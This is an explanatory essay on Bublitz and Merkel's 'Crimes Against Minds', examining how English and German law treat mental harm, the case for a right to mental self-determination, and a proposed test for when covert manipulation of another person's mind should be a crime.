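# Bublitz and Merkel's "Crimes Against Minds": When Is Changing Another Person's Mind a Crime?

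## What gap in the law did Bublitz and Merkel see?

"Crimes Against Minds" is an article on criminal law and human rights by two German legal scholars, Jan Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel. It was published in *Criminal Law and Philosophy* in 2014 with the subtitle "On Mental Manipulations, Harms and a Human Right to Mental Self-Determination". Bublitz and Merkel claim that the law protects bodies and brains systematically but minds only piecemeal. In their view, lawyers have hardly explored the underlying question of how one person may legitimately change another's mental states. They propose a human right to mental self-determination (roughly, the right to decide what happens in one's own mind) and a new criminal offence covering severe interventions in other people's minds.

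Merkel took up the chair in criminal law and legal philosophy at the University of Hamburg in 2000, according to the short biography published with his research report *Interventionen ins Ich und das Recht auf mentale Selbstbestimmung*, which he wrote after a fellowship year in 2013–14. Bublitz is in the same law faculty and has since written about psychedelic therapy in *Zur strafrechtlichen Lage von Therapien mit Psychedelika* (2024). Their joint article is older than its print date suggests. Its digital identifier includes the year 2012 and the newest works in its bibliography are from 2011, so the "novel technologies" they worry about are the scanners, implants and drugs of about 2010.

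### The body as the yardstick

The complaint about minds rests on a comparison with bodies. Lawyers speak of a right to bodily integrity, which Douglas and Forsberg define in *Three Rationales for a Legal Right to Mental Integrity* (2021) as a right against significant, non-consensual interference with one's body. They imagine an intruder who creeps into a bedroom and injects the sleeper with a tiny amount of sterile saline, which has no noticeable effect. The intruder has still wronged the sleeper, and not only by trespassing. Likewise, under English law, touching people without their consent can be both a civil wrong and a crime, whether or not it hurts them. In *Protecting Minds* (2026), Douglas still treats the bodily right as common ground but has to argue for a matching right for the mind.

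Bublitz and Merkel open their article by pointing out that it may be a crime to cut another person's hair, touch them firmly without any sexual intent, or cause them a few seconds of minor pain, but that deliberately causing someone mental suffering often is not. They call this "a bit strange".

Bublitz and Merkel have two complaints. The first is that a person can suffer badly without anyone having committed a crime. The second is that someone can change a person's desires or beliefs without making them suffer at all, which is the mental counterpart of the saline injection. This second complaint goes beyond the familiar debate about emotional harm.

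### When mental harm counts as bodily harm

Two English decisions they cite show where judges have drawn the line. In the Court of Appeal's *Regina v Mike Chan Fook* (1993), the defendant suspected that his fiancée's engagement ring had been stolen by Sidney Martins, a French student lodging with her family in London. He interrogated Martins aggressively, dragged him upstairs and locked him in his room. Martins tried to escape from the window on knotted sheets, fell, and broke his wrist. The two men disagreed about whether Chan Fook had hit Martins. Prosecutors charged Chan Fook with assault occasioning actual bodily harm, under section 47 of the Offences Against the Person Act 1861, and argued that Martins's mental state would qualify as such harm even if Chan Fook had not hit him. The trial judge told the jury that a "hysterical or nervous condition" could be enough, and the jury convicted.

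The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction but accepted part of the prosecution's argument. Lord Justice Hobhouse held that a person's body includes the nervous system and the brain, so a psychiatric injury can be a bodily one. But fear, distress and panic do not count, and neither does any state of mind that is not evidence of "some identifiable clinical condition". If the defence disputes the injury, the prosecution must call an expert. Hobhouse had a sensible reason for this limit, since a simple assault can consist in making someone expect immediate violence. If that fear were itself bodily harm, many simple assaults would automatically become the aggravated offence. He also remarked that, in ordinary language, a "state" of mind is not something one can injure, a view very different from Bublitz and Merkel's.

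The second decision is the House of Lords' *Regina v. Burstow; Regina v. Ireland* (1997). Ireland had made silent telephone calls, mostly at night, to three women over three months. Burstow had stalked a woman after she broke off their relationship. He telephoned her, turned up at her home and workplace, photographed her family and sent a menacing note, and she developed a severe depressive illness. Neither case depended on physical violence. Both men had been sentenced to three years in prison, and the Lords dismissed their appeals. Lord Steyn held that a recognisable psychiatric illness can amount to bodily harm under all three of the Act's main injury offences, the most serious of which carries a life sentence. He conceded that the legislators of 1861 would not have had such illness in mind, but thought this irrelevant because judges should read the Act in light of current science. Like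 Hobhouse, he separated illness from "simple states of fear, or problems in coping with every day life", and he left the exact boundary to psychiatrists.

According to a note by the LCCSA, a London association of criminal solicitors, the Court of Appeal still kept to this distinction between psychiatric injury and other states of mind in *R v D* (2006). The court reasoned that any flexibility would make the scope of "bodily harm" uncertain.

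English law has one other relevant statute, the Protection from Harassment Act 1997, which makes the opening puzzle look a little overstated. In a 2021 comparative study, *Psychische Integrität als strafrechtlich zu schützendes Rechtsgut*, Nisco says that emotional harm entered English criminal legislation with this Act. Alarm or distress can be enough under the Act, without a diagnosis. But the Act requires a course of conduct, so it does not cover a single act of deliberate cruelty. It also does not cover influence that leaves its target content.

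Germany, Bublitz and Merkel's own jurisdiction, is stricter about when mental harm counts as a crime. Nisco finds no general offence there that protects the psyche. The offence of causing bodily injury, section 223 of the criminal code, covers damage to health, but the courts count mental impairments only if they put the body into a pathological condition that a doctor could verify physically. When the legislature made stalking a crime in 2007, it avoided naming the victim's fear or misery as the harm. It required a serious disruption of the victim's way of life, such as a change of home or job, so suffering alone was not enough. Since a reform in 2017, the stalker's conduct need only be apt to cause such disruption.

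Victims can also sue, but civil courts limit claims for mental harm in much the same way. Teff (2009), in *Righting mental harms*, points out that English negligence law allows damages for a minor cut, but allows them for mental harm without physical injury only if the harm amounts to a recognisable psychiatric illness. Bublitz and Merkel doubt that a better civil remedy would be enough. Civil courts in many European countries award compensation but no punitive damages, and they think compensation alone is too weak to deter people from tampering with minds.

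### Why not call every mental harm a brain injury?

Lord Steyn supported his ruling by saying that neurotic illnesses affect the central nervous system, because emotions such as fear and anxiety "are brain functions". But the ordinary fear that he had just excluded is also a brain function, and so are preferences. Something other than the brain's involvement must therefore distinguish illness from ordinary fear.

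Bublitz and Merkel describe the relation between mind and brain using supervenience, a term from the philosophy of mind. Mental states supervene on brain states if a person's mental state cannot differ without some difference in the brain. This leaves open whether mental states are brain states, and Bublitz and Merkel note that philosophers with opposed views accept some version of it. They also decline to say that brain states "cause" mental states, at least in the sense criminal lawyers give the word.

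Bublitz and Merkel reject the argument that existing offences already cover every mental harm because every mental harm is a bodily harm. The argument relies on supervenience: every mental harm comes with a change in the brain, and the brain is part of the body. Bublitz and Merkel reply that equating mental properties with properties of the brain isn't logically necessary and depends on a theory that still lacks philosophical clarification, let alone empirical proof. They don't claim that the theory is false, but they think it is premature to base law on it before anyone can adequately describe the symptoms of mental disorders in physical terms.

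Even if the theory were true, it would be hard to apply in practice. Brains change constantly, including when someone learns a telephone number or falls in love. An examiner who saw only the tissue often couldn't tell which changes were injuries, because that depends on their effect on how the person feels, thinks and copes. Psychiatrists also classify many disorders by symptoms. Bublitz and Merkel therefore offer committed reductionists a compromise in which lawmakers may say they are protecting brain states, as long as they identify the relevant states by their mental effects.

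Bublitz and Merkel therefore reject both extremes. They blame the law's one-sidedness on dualism, the view that mind and body are separate things, and they don't want to correct it by creating purely mental harms that are independent of the brain. The opposite extreme, reducing the mind to the brain, would lead judges to look for neural damage and miss a victim whose brain is healthy but whose decisions someone else has manipulated.

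This argument only slightly weakens the English approach to psychiatric illness. Without Lord Steyn's remark about brain functions, a court could still ask a psychiatrist whether the victim has a recognised disorder. The argument is stronger against the idea that the law covers the mind because the courts have counted the brain as part of the body.

### Three cases that a clinical test lets through

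In one of Bublitz and Merkel's examples, a restaurant spikes its guests' drinks with an appetite enhancer. They say this is not completely fictitious, citing a 2001 experiment in which the hormone ghrelin increased people's appetite and food intake, and they report that food experts accuse some companies of adding appetite stimulants to their products. Existing law comes fairly close to covering the case because the substance passes through the body. Food-safety rules would presumably forbid the additive, and the 1861 Act contains a separate offence of giving someone a "noxious thing" in order to injure, aggrieve or annoy them. But a guest who is merely hungrier has no injury in Hobhouse's sense, and the restaurateur's aim is to sell more food, not to annoy anyone. These rules deal with what the substance does to the guest's body, and none of them addresses the restaurateur secretly making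 her want a second course.

In another example, an online shop uses subliminal images, which customers see too briefly to notice. Offences against the body hardly apply, because customers have not swallowed anything and light falling on a retina is not a touch. Fraud also fits badly, because the shop may not have lied about its goods. Advertising rules may prohibit the technique, but they regulate trade and do not treat the customer as the victim of an offence against the person. The seriousness of the case depends on how well such images work. Istace (2023), in *Protecting the mental realm*, cites an experiment in which subliminal exposure to national flags affected political thought and behaviour. This is some evidence that subliminal images can influence people, but it does not show that a shop could use them to increase sales.

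In the third example, someone covertly alters another person's brain activity through an implanted electrode. Surgeons already implant electrodes for deep brain stimulation, a treatment for conditions such as Parkinson's disease, and Bublitz and Merkel cite a 2009 warning about the security of these devices. Merkel later described the culprit as a hacker who alters a victim's personality and behaviour, though he admitted that the scenario still had an element of science fiction. He also wrote that the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, a 2001 treaty, does not cover this kind of attack. That seems too strong, because the treaty requires states to punish unauthorised access to computer systems, and the controller of a brain implant is probably one. A prosecutor could therefore charge the hacker with unauthorised access, but that charge would address the attack on the device and not the change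 in the victim. The law of bodily harm would add little unless the victim became ill, and becoming suddenly calmer or more trusting is not a clinical condition.

### Why lawyers left the mind alone

Nisco reports that Bublitz has called the psyche largely a "terra incognita" for legal scholars. Merkel explains that they saw no need to study it. International human rights documents have guaranteed freedom of thought since 1948, but he finds that the guarantee has never played a noticeable part in legal practice, because everyone assumed that the inside of a person's head was out of reach. His favourite illustration comes from Justice Frank Murphy's 1942 dissent in *Jones v. Opelika*, which said that even the most tyrannical government is "powerless to control the inward workings of the mind". Merkel credits the sentence to the US Supreme Court, but it shows what a judge could assume at the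 time, not what the Court ruled. Merkel argues that neuroscience has ended this confidence by making it possible to reach deep into other people's brains.

Istace similarly writes that lawyers long regarded the mind as an "impregnable fortress", and that the drafters of the main human rights treaties had scarcely heard of the idea that someone might interfere with it. His account is not fully independent of Bublitz and Merkel's, because for the drafters' views he relies on a 2001 book by Leonard Hammer that they also use.

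The history is also older than either account suggests. In 1832 the German jurist Paul Johann Anselm von Feuerbach published a book on Kaspar Hauser, a youth who said he had grown up locked in a dark cell, and presented the case as a "crime against the life of the soul". According to Nisco, Feuerbach wanted a statute against such crimes, but Carl Joseph Anton Mittermaier, who edited later editions of Feuerbach's textbook, dismissed the proposal as groundless. Mittermaier objected that nobody could define the offence with certainty and that other laws easily covered the cases that deserved punishment. He did not argue that the soul was beyond reach. Both objections are still in use, and the first reappears in *R v D*.

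New ways of detecting mental activity, which Bublitz and Merkel count among their reasons for reform, might help with the worry that mental states are too private to prove in court, but they would not answer an objection about vague definitions. Merkel is also cautious about brain imaging. He describes it as inferring mental information from large amounts of data, well short of reading thoughts, and he would let defendants use it to clear themselves but bar prosecutors from using it to prove guilt. He was writing about lie detection, not victims' injuries. If the same caution applied to a scan of the victim, a prosecutor in the restaurant case would still have to prove by ordinary evidence that the guest's hunger was not her own.

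## What is the right to mental self-determination, and is it needed?

Bublitz and Merkel's remedy starts with human rights law and then turns to the criminal code. Human rights primarily bind states, but a state can also breach them by failing to protect people from one another. In *M.C. v. Bulgaria* (2003), the European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints under the European Convention on Human Rights, held that states must give people effective legal protection against rape. If people have a right against interference with their minds, a state whose criminal law does not cover such interference may be failing in a comparable duty.

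### Two sides of the right

The right to mental self-determination has a negative and a positive side. The negative side is freedom from severe interference by the state or by other people. Someone can interfere by altering another person's mind, for example with a drug, but a legislature can also interfere by imposing duties that concern the mind. A law ordering witnesses to take a memory-enhancing pill would interfere with them even before they took it.

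The positive side of the right is the freedom to shape one's own mind, including "the content of one's thoughts, consciousness or any other mental phenomena". People exercise it when they meditate, see a therapist, take a psychoactive drug or stimulate their brains electrically. Bublitz and Merkel complain that ethicists recommend policies on enhancing healthy minds without first asking which fundamental rights are involved.

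Later writers often separate the two sides. Douglas and Forsberg use "mental integrity" for the negative side alone, because it matches the right to bodily integrity. Most of the debate is about this side because the proposed crime depends on it.

Bublitz (2020), in *The Nascent Right to Psychological Integrity and Mental Self-Determination*, roughly defines the mind for legal purposes as all conscious and non-conscious mental states, events and processes, including emotions, moods and underlying psychological mechanisms. On this definition, the restaurant guest's appetite is part of her mind even though it is neither a belief nor a decision.

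Some philosophers would go further and count certain objects as parts of the mind. Their standard example is Otto, a man with dementia who keeps addresses in a notebook and uses it as other people use their memories. In *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies* (2024), Tesink, Douglas and colleagues point out that if the notebook is part of Otto's mind, tearing out a page could infringe his mental integrity. This theory of the mind would greatly widen the right, but they don't endorse it.

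### A government that could change beliefs painlessly

Bublitz and Merkel ask readers to imagine that neurotechnology lets a government do what Maoist indoctrination managed only in part. Their argument can be set out as follows:

1. A government could change people's beliefs and desires without pain, bodily injury or lengthy indoctrination.
2. The law must obviously bar it from doing so, or at least demand a serious justification.
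3. Therefore people must have a right against such interference.

Douglas and Forsberg think the last step needs more argument. Perhaps states should keep out of people's minds simply because interfering typically does more harm than good. A government shouldn't waste tax money either, but the reason need not be that each taxpayer has a right against waste.

The missing step matters because a ban based only on expected harm is no longer justified when the harm disappears. If a government could reliably make its citizens calmer and happier, they would have little to object to on grounds of harm. With a right, they could still object, just as the sleeper in the previous section could object to a harmless injection of saline.

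Douglas and Forsberg therefore look for cases in which harm cannot explain the wrong. In one, a barista thinks a regular customer looks a little down and secretly puts a mild, short-acting antidepressant in his coffee, which lifts his mood for a few hours. In the other, she thinks he looks wheezy and secretly gives him a mild asthma drug, which helps him breathe. Both drugs enter his body in the same way and do him some good. Yet giving him the antidepressant seems to them more seriously wrong, or wrong in a different way. They suggest that in that case the barista also breaks a duty not to interfere with other people's minds.

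This improves on the original argument, because neither the barista's motive nor the bodily intrusion can explain the difference. The comparison controls less well for risk. A man in an artificially good mood might agree to something he would otherwise refuse, while easier breathing is unlikely to affect his decisions. Someone who prefers the harm explanation could therefore say that the antidepressant is more dangerous. But the danger is that he will make decisions that aren't fully his own, which is very close to what the right is supposed to prevent.

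Even if the duty exists, it is a moral duty, and we need a further argument to show that the law should enforce it by creating a right. Douglas and Forsberg assume this step without defending it. They are also unsure whether the case for a legal right to mental integrity succeeds, and they allow that there may be a decisive case against it.

### From owning a body to owning a mind

Bublitz and Merkel also offer an argument for people who already believe in strong rights over the body. On the libertarian view, which goes back to John Locke, people own their bodies. Bublitz and Merkel add that a person's mind makes her who she is even more than her body does, so anyone who accepts self-ownership of the body has a compelling reason to accept it for the mind.

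The argument will not persuade people who reject self-ownership, and even Bublitz and Merkel do not find the concept fully satisfactory, because it sounds too much like owning things. English law, for example, traditionally recognises no property in the human body, although the Court of Appeal made an exception for stored sperm in 2009.

Douglas and Forsberg show that the argument doesn't depend on the idea of property. Some philosophers base the right to bodily integrity on a person's sovereignty over herself, by analogy with a state's sovereignty over its territory. Others base it on her interest in autonomy, meaning control over her own life. Both justifications seem to apply to the mind too. Hypnotising someone against her will, for example, takes away her control over her life at least as clearly as an unwanted injection does.

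Minds still differ from bodies in an important way, because people can go about their lives without touching strangers but can hardly talk to anyone without changing what that person thinks or feels. Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby and Peter Ubel raise this as a general objection to a right to mental integrity. According to Aas's *In defence of mental integrity*, they argue that the right would demand too much, since people have no general duty to refrain from influencing or interpreting the minds of others.

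The same problem arises on a smaller scale for the right to bodily integrity. Douglas and Forsberg note that someone who makes you retch by spiking your drink infringes your bodily integrity, but someone who does it by telling you a disgusting story doesn't. Whether an act infringes this right already depends on the means used and how significant the effect is. A right over the mind could have similar limits, so the objection doesn't defeat such a right, but defenders of the right have to say which means it forbids.

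### Is the right already in the law?

Bublitz and Merkel also argue that the right is implicit in existing law. Liberal legal systems hold people responsible on the assumption that they decide freely and mainly shape their own preferences. To be consistent, a system that relies on this assumption must also protect people's power to decide, and so must recognise a right to mental self-determination.

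The premise about responsibility is reasonable, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it alone. A legal system could also restore consistency by excusing people whose minds someone else had altered. It would then no longer blame victims of manipulation, but it would give them no claim against the manipulator. Bublitz and Merkel also need the premise that the law values free decisions and doesn't merely presuppose them.

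Bublitz and Merkel find support for that premise in freedom of thought, which the US Supreme Court called "the matrix, the indispensable condition, of nearly every other form of freedom" in *Palko v. Connecticut* (1937). They admit that "thought" is vague, but argue that meaningful protection has to include emotional states, because psychologists and neuroscientists have found that emotion and reasoning are closely connected and that good decisions seem to require both.

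This argument appeals to existing law, so a judge could use it, whereas the arguments from painless manipulation and self-ownership are better suited to a legislature deciding what the law should be. It also makes the proposal less radical, because a right that is already implicit mainly needs to be recognized rather than invented. But if the law already contains the right, it is unclear why anyone should add it.

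### Would bodily integrity be enough?

Most ways of interfering with a mind involve a drug or a device that also interferes with the body, so perhaps the law can treat them as bodily intrusions, without a separate right to mental self-determination. Forced hypnosis would be an exception, but it is very rare. Douglas and Forsberg call this the existing protection objection.

Douglas and Forsberg's reply depends on how much the new right would cover. If it extended to computer games that use random rewards to encourage addiction, or to endless social media feeds, the right to bodily integrity could not replace it, because these products don't touch anyone. The objection is more serious if the new right covers only the most obvious cases, such as altering someone's brain without consent. They answer it by considering transcranial magnetic stimulation, which uses a magnetic field to change brain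 activity.

Douglas and Forsberg imagine that your housemate, a budding neuroscientist, notices that your leg is sore after a half-marathon. She creeps into your room at night and holds magnets just above your scalp, which reduces the pain over the following days. She hasn't touched you and you feel better, but she has clearly done something wrong. Douglas and Forsberg doubt that the law of bodily integrity could deal adequately with what she did. They have the same doubt about optogenetics, which uses light to control nerve cells, usually genetically modified ones, and can sometimes work through the skull.

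Rules that require touching do not cover the housemate case. A broader idea of bodily integrity handles it better, because a magnetic field that changes the activity of someone's brain physically interferes with her body. A court that already counts the brain as part of the body could treat the field like an unwanted injection, but this reasoning would not cover the online shop's subliminal images.

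### A new right or an old one?

The other version of the question is whether existing human rights are enough. In 2020 Bublitz and Sabine Michalowski debated this in two chapters of the same handbook. Bublitz defended a right "to self-determine what is in and on one's mind". He accepted that the rights to mental integrity, private life and freedom of thought already cover parts of it, but he thought a new, standalone right was needed to fill the gaps.

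Michalowski (2020), in *Critical Reflections on the Need for a Right to Mental Self-Determination*, found the proposal thought-provoking but questioned the need for it. She suggested, for example, that someone who wants to use mind-changing tools might rely on the right to respect for private life in Article 8 of the European Convention. If so, even the positive side of Bublitz's right, which is furthest from the traditional guarantees, may already have a legal basis.

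The European Court's decisions give her suggestion some support. In *Pretty v. the United Kingdom* (2002), the court called personal autonomy an important principle behind Article 8, and in *Parrillo v. Italy* (2015) it said that private life includes a right to self-determination. But the court has limited this idea. Diane Pretty, who wanted help to die, lost because the court accepted that a total ban on assisted suicide protected others from abuse. In a later case, the court found that hunting was too remote from a person's autonomy for Article 8 to protect it. Changing one's own mood or memory is surely more intimate than hunting, but a government could still defend a drug ban by pointing to the risks.

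Mental integrity, the negative side, has a firmer basis, because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and the UN convention on the rights of people with disabilities both protect it by name. However, as Tesink and colleagues observe, neither document defines it. The case for a new right is therefore weaker than it looked when Bublitz and Merkel were writing, but someone still has to work out what the existing rights forbid.

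### The trouble with an absolute right

Freedom of thought seems the obvious right to base the new protection on, but it is absolute, so a state can never justify infringing it. Ligthart, Bublitz and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Right to Freedom of Thought*, say it forbids forcing people to reveal their thoughts, punishing them for their thoughts, and impermissibly altering their thoughts. The word "impermissibly" leaves open which ways of altering thoughts are forbidden. Malcolm Evans, a scholar of religious liberty, warned in 1997 that if "thought" covered everything in people's heads, the right might prohibit advertising outright. The drafters of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights had the same worry, and agreed that ordinary persuasion should not count as a violation.

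Advertising is one difficulty among several. Ligthart (2025), in *What is Thought, or what Should it Be?*, mentions compulsory schooling, involuntary psychiatric treatment and the duty of witnesses to tell a court what they remember. All three interfere with thoughts in some sense, but few people would want to abolish them all.

Bublitz and Merkel saw this problem in 2014. They accepted that freedom of thought protects against severe interference with opinions and thinking, and added that "there ought to be another, presumably non-absolute right protecting the mind". On this view, a qualified right protects against most interference with the mind, and freedom of thought is its absolute core.

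European law already has layers of this kind. Article 8 protects physical and psychological integrity, but only as a qualified right. According to Ligthart, Dore-Horgan and Meynen (2023), in *The various faces of vulnerability*, a state that treated an offender's brain with a weak electric current without valid consent would have to show that the treatment had a basis in domestic law and a legitimate aim, such as preventing crime. The treatment would also have to meet a pressing social need and be proportionate to its aim. Article 3, which prohibits torture and inhuman or degrading treatment, allows no such defence, but it applies only to treatment that reaches a minimum level of severity.

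A severity threshold could do the same for freedom of thought, though it would make the right less absolute than it sounds. Under Article 3, judges weigh circumstances such as the victim's age and health, the method and the setting to decide whether treatment crosses the threshold. If it does, the state can't defend the treatment by pointing to its benefits.

A more drastic solution is to make the right to freedom of thought less absolute. *Reconsidering the absolute nature of the right to freedom of thought* argues that the right is not completely absolute in established law and should not be. A less absolute right would avoid the overreach but weaken the one guarantee that a government cannot outweigh by appealing to public safety.

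### What counts as a thought?

Bublitz and Ligthart disagree about how to narrow the absolute right. Ligthart would narrow the meaning of "thought". On what he calls the Moderate view, the right mainly protects thoughts that have a major impact on how a person lives, such as political or philosophical convictions, and would usually not cover a preference for tea over coffee. Bublitz prefers a broad reading of "thought" and would exclude trivial cases by asking how serious the interference is.

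Ligthart makes two legal arguments. The first is that the drafters of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights added "thought" to "religion" and "conscience" because they wanted to protect philosophical, political and scientific views too. The second is that the European Court has repeatedly said that freedom of thought, conscience and religion covers only views of "a certain level of cogency, seriousness, cohesion and importance".

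Bublitz answers that the drafters' examples were not a complete list, and Ligthart largely concedes this. As for the court's formula, Bublitz points out that the cases are mostly about people acting on their beliefs. Courts have good reason to be strict in such cases, because a protected belief can exempt someone from a general duty such as military service. Judges can protect unexpressed thoughts more broadly, because these create no such exemptions and generally harm no one.

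Ligthart replies that the formula must apply to inner thoughts as well. Article 9 of the Convention gives people a right to manifest their religion or beliefs, but leaves the expression of thoughts to the right to freedom of expression. So when the court refers to "thought" under Article 9, it can only mean thoughts that people keep to themselves. This is a good reading of the text, but Ligthart admits that the court has never applied the formula in a case about inner thought. Bublitz better explains why a court might want to depart from it.

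Ligthart's and Bublitz's views differ little in practice. Ligthart agrees that a threshold for interference may be suitable, and Bublitz would count both the importance of the thought and the intrusiveness of the means towards it. The restaurant guest probably has no claim under freedom of thought on either view. Ligthart would consider her appetite too trivial to be a protected thought, and for Bublitz an unwanted second course is unlikely to be a serious enough interference. She would have to rely on the qualified right to mental integrity, which would also have to cover most other everyday manipulation.

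### Bublitz turns against new rights

Since 2014 other people have proposed human rights to protect the mind, and Bublitz has become one of the sharpest critics of these proposals. The Neurorights Initiative, a campaign with roots in neuroscience, asks governments to adopt five "neurorights", including rights to mental privacy and free will. Its advice apparently helped persuade Chile's legislature to amend the constitution. In *Novel Neurorights*, Bublitz (2022) argues that nobody should adopt the five rights and that the lobbying for them should stop.

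Bublitz worries mainly about inflation, in which human rights lose their special force because every important interest becomes one. Human rights also restrict what democratic majorities may decide, so anyone who proposes a new one has to show that it is necessary. The Initiative argued that the Universal Declaration could not deal with neurotechnology because its drafters had not foreseen it in 1948. Bublitz replies that lawmakers write rights in general terms so that they will apply to unforeseen cases.

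In 2025 the Universitat Oberta de Catalunya interviewed him under the headline *We don't need new neurorights, we should develop the ones we have*. He called the idea of neurorights misguided because rights to freedom of thought and mental integrity already exist, and said it was wrong to consider existing rights insufficient.

This is hard to reconcile with his 2020 chapter, where he found gaps in those same rights and wanted a new one to fill them. It fits better with "Crimes Against Minds", where Bublitz and Merkel called for "stand alone protection" of the mind but also argued that the right was already implicit in the law. A lawyer who believes this can pursue the right by interpreting existing guarantees. Bublitz has changed his mind about the need for a separate right much more than about what the law should forbid. In the UOC interview he still wanted a default ban on altering people's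 minds through their brains without consent, with exceptions only in extraordinary circumstances.

It is fair to hold the 2014 proposal to his burden of proof too. The examples of the restaurant, the online shop and the hacked implant are evidence of gaps in criminal law, which a legislature could fill without creating a new human right. Bublitz seems to accept this division between criminal law and human rights. In the same interview he said that severe interference might require new criminal offences.

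## When does influencing another mind become a crime?

People change one another's minds all the time, so Bublitz and Merkel need a test that separates crimes from arguments, advertisements and heartbreak. They say everyone should refrain from severely interfering with another person's mental integrity "by undermining mental control or exploiting pre-existing mental weaknesses".

A severe effect on someone's mind is not enough to make causing it a crime. A woman whose husband has an affair may suffer terribly, and the criminal law may leave him unpunished. But Bublitz and Merkel think it should be impermissible to cause her the same pain with a "lovesickness pill", even if the pill produces identical brain activity.

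Mental control is a person's ability to notice, examine, resist or integrate an influence. Bublitz and Merkel think people have only a limited amount of it. Ligthart (2025) reports in *The right to mental integrity in the age of neurotechnology* that they concede we cannot concentrate as we wish, remember everything we want to, or change a belief just by wanting to. So undermining control must mean taking away the limited chance a person normally has to deal with an influence, since she never had complete mastery over her mind.

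### Two routes into a mind

Bublitz and Merkel call an intervention indirect if it works through a stimulus that a person takes in through her senses, consciously or not, and that her psychological mechanisms then process. All conscious communication is indirect. A direct intervention, such as a drug or an electric current, reaches the brain by another route. Roughly, indirect interventions give the mind input it is adapted to process, while direct interventions change the mechanisms that process it.

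They offer these definitions tentatively but don't think the definitions depend on any particular theory of mind and brain. Someone who believes the mind is nothing but the brain can still accept that a sentence and a sedative affect it through different processes.

The route matters to Bublitz and Merkel because it affects control. If a friend urges you to leave your job, you can ask for her reasons, check them, or change the subject. You can't do this with a drug, and although you may notice that you feel strangely cheerful, by then it has already worked. They also mention authenticity, a person's interest in having a personality that is really her own. They want it protected from other people, and they leave each person to decide what her authentic personality is.

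Speech therefore usually passes the test, even when it hurts. In an example Ligthart discusses, someone you love sincerely tells you that you are a disappointment. This could be devastating, but you can argue with it, and few people think you have a right never to hear it. Speech can still fail the test if it exploits a weakness the listener already had, as a fortune-teller may do when she talks a newly bereaved man out of his savings.

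An indirect intervention can still undermine control. Subliminal images are indirect, because they reach the viewer through her eyes and her mind processes them, but she cannot examine something she doesn't know she has seen. Directness is good evidence that someone has lost control, but the test does not require it. Philosophers have criticized even this modest use of the distinction between direct and indirect interventions, and the next section covers their arguments.

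In a later talk to the German Ethics Council, *Eine kleine Ergänzung aus der Sicht des Rechts* (Merkel 2018), Merkel described the right more narrowly, as protecting people against sufficiently weighty interventions that act directly on the brain without their consent. On that version, the online shop's subliminal images would not infringe the right. The 2014 wording is better here, because the shop's customers have no more chance to resist than the guests whose drinks the restaurant spikes.

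### The same hunger, four ways

In Bublitz and Merkel's example, a restaurant spikes the drink of a diner who has eaten enough, so that she becomes hungry again and orders a second course. We can illustrate the test by imagining that the restaurant could also use the smell of baking bread, a poster of a dessert, or a picture of the dessert flashed on a screen too briefly for her to notice.

The poster and the spiked drink may affect her body in much the same way, so a court could not tell the lawful case from the unlawful one by measuring hormones. In the experiment behind the spiked drink, researchers infused the hormone ghrelin into people's veins. (The restaurateur would need a different substance, since the stomach would digest ghrelin in a drink.) According to the Max Planck Institute of Psychiatry's *Pictures of food create feelings of hunger* (2012), ghrelin in the blood of healthy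 young men rose when they looked at pictures of food, so an ordinary poster might raise the same hormone.

The test depends on how the hunger came about. The spiked drink is a direct intervention, and the diner has no chance to resist it. The smell of bread also involves molecules that enter her body, but she perceives it and can recognise it as a temptation. If the restaurant instead released an odourless appetite drug into the air, that would be a direct intervention. The poster is indirect and openly persuasive. The flashed picture is also indirect, but it undermines her control, as the drug does.

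So the drink and the flashed picture meet the condition about control, but it is less clear that they are severe. If severity depends on the change in the diner's mind, an unwanted appetite for dessert is trivial, and one of Bublitz and Merkel's own examples is not a crime. Ligthart suggests that an interference is more severe the less control it leaves, which would make secretly drugging the diner more serious than the appetite it causes. He is discussing when a state can justify infringing a human right. The idea works less well in a criminal offence, because it would count the loss of control twice and the severity requirement would no longer filter out petty cases. A legislature would do better to measure severity mainly by the mental change and let food regulators deal with the restaurant. Dosing a regular customer for months until she ate compulsively would be much more severe.

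The diner has no particular weakness, so the other half of the test needs another variation. Suppose a delivery app detects that a user is recovering from binge eating and sends him offers of cake at the hour when he usually relapses. He sees every offer and knows it is an advertisement, so the app has exploited a weakness without bypassing his awareness.

An eating disorder is clearly a weakness, but Bublitz and Merkel also cite 2007 research by Roy Baumeister and colleagues, which treated willpower as a limited resource that runs on glucose. If tired willpower counts as a weakness, any shop that stays open late risks criminal liability. The science also looks weaker now. In 2016, 23 laboratories tried to reproduce the basic finding that self-control runs down with use, and found almost no effect.

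The problem is greater for biases that everyone has. Faraoni (2023), in *Persuasive Technology and computational manipulation*, wants mental self-determination to protect people from AI systems that learn a user's individual biases and keep rearranging a website to exploit them. He calls this hypernudging, after the "nudge", a way of presenting options that makes one choice more likely. But a cafeteria that puts the salad in front of the dessert also relies on a bias, so an offence that covered every exploited bias would cover the cafeteria too. A legislature would have to limit the offence to unusual vulnerabilities or to unusually precise ways of exploiting them.

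### What would a prosecutor have to prove?

In Merkel's best example, a manager is in hostile negotiations with a competitor over a company takeover. During a break, he has his secretary fill the conference room with oxytocin, an odourless hormone. When the competitor comes back, he finds the manager likeable, trusts him completely and signs the contract. Merkel says the manager would have gone unpunished under the German law of the time, because he had not committed bodily injury, coercion or fraud.

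This case seems to meet the whole test. The competitor did not consent, the substance reached his brain without his perceiving it, and he signed a major contract because of it. But the substance might not work. Bublitz and Merkel cite a 2005 experiment in which oxytocin increased people's trust, but a 2020 replication, co-authored by one of the original researchers, did not find the overall effect. The example is therefore stronger evidence of a gap in the law than of a present danger.

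Consent explains why the same act can be treatment or manipulation. A patient who takes an antidepressant to feel better has agreed to a direct intervention. Ligthart argues that people also implicitly consent to many everyday influences, for example by choosing to read the news or continuing to listen to an argument. A diner who sits beside an open kitchen has implicitly accepted the smell, but she cannot have accepted a drug she does not know about. Consent is a separate requirement from control. A psychiatric patient may understand exactly what an injection will do and refuse it. A doctor who gives it anyway has not deceived her, but has acted without her consent.

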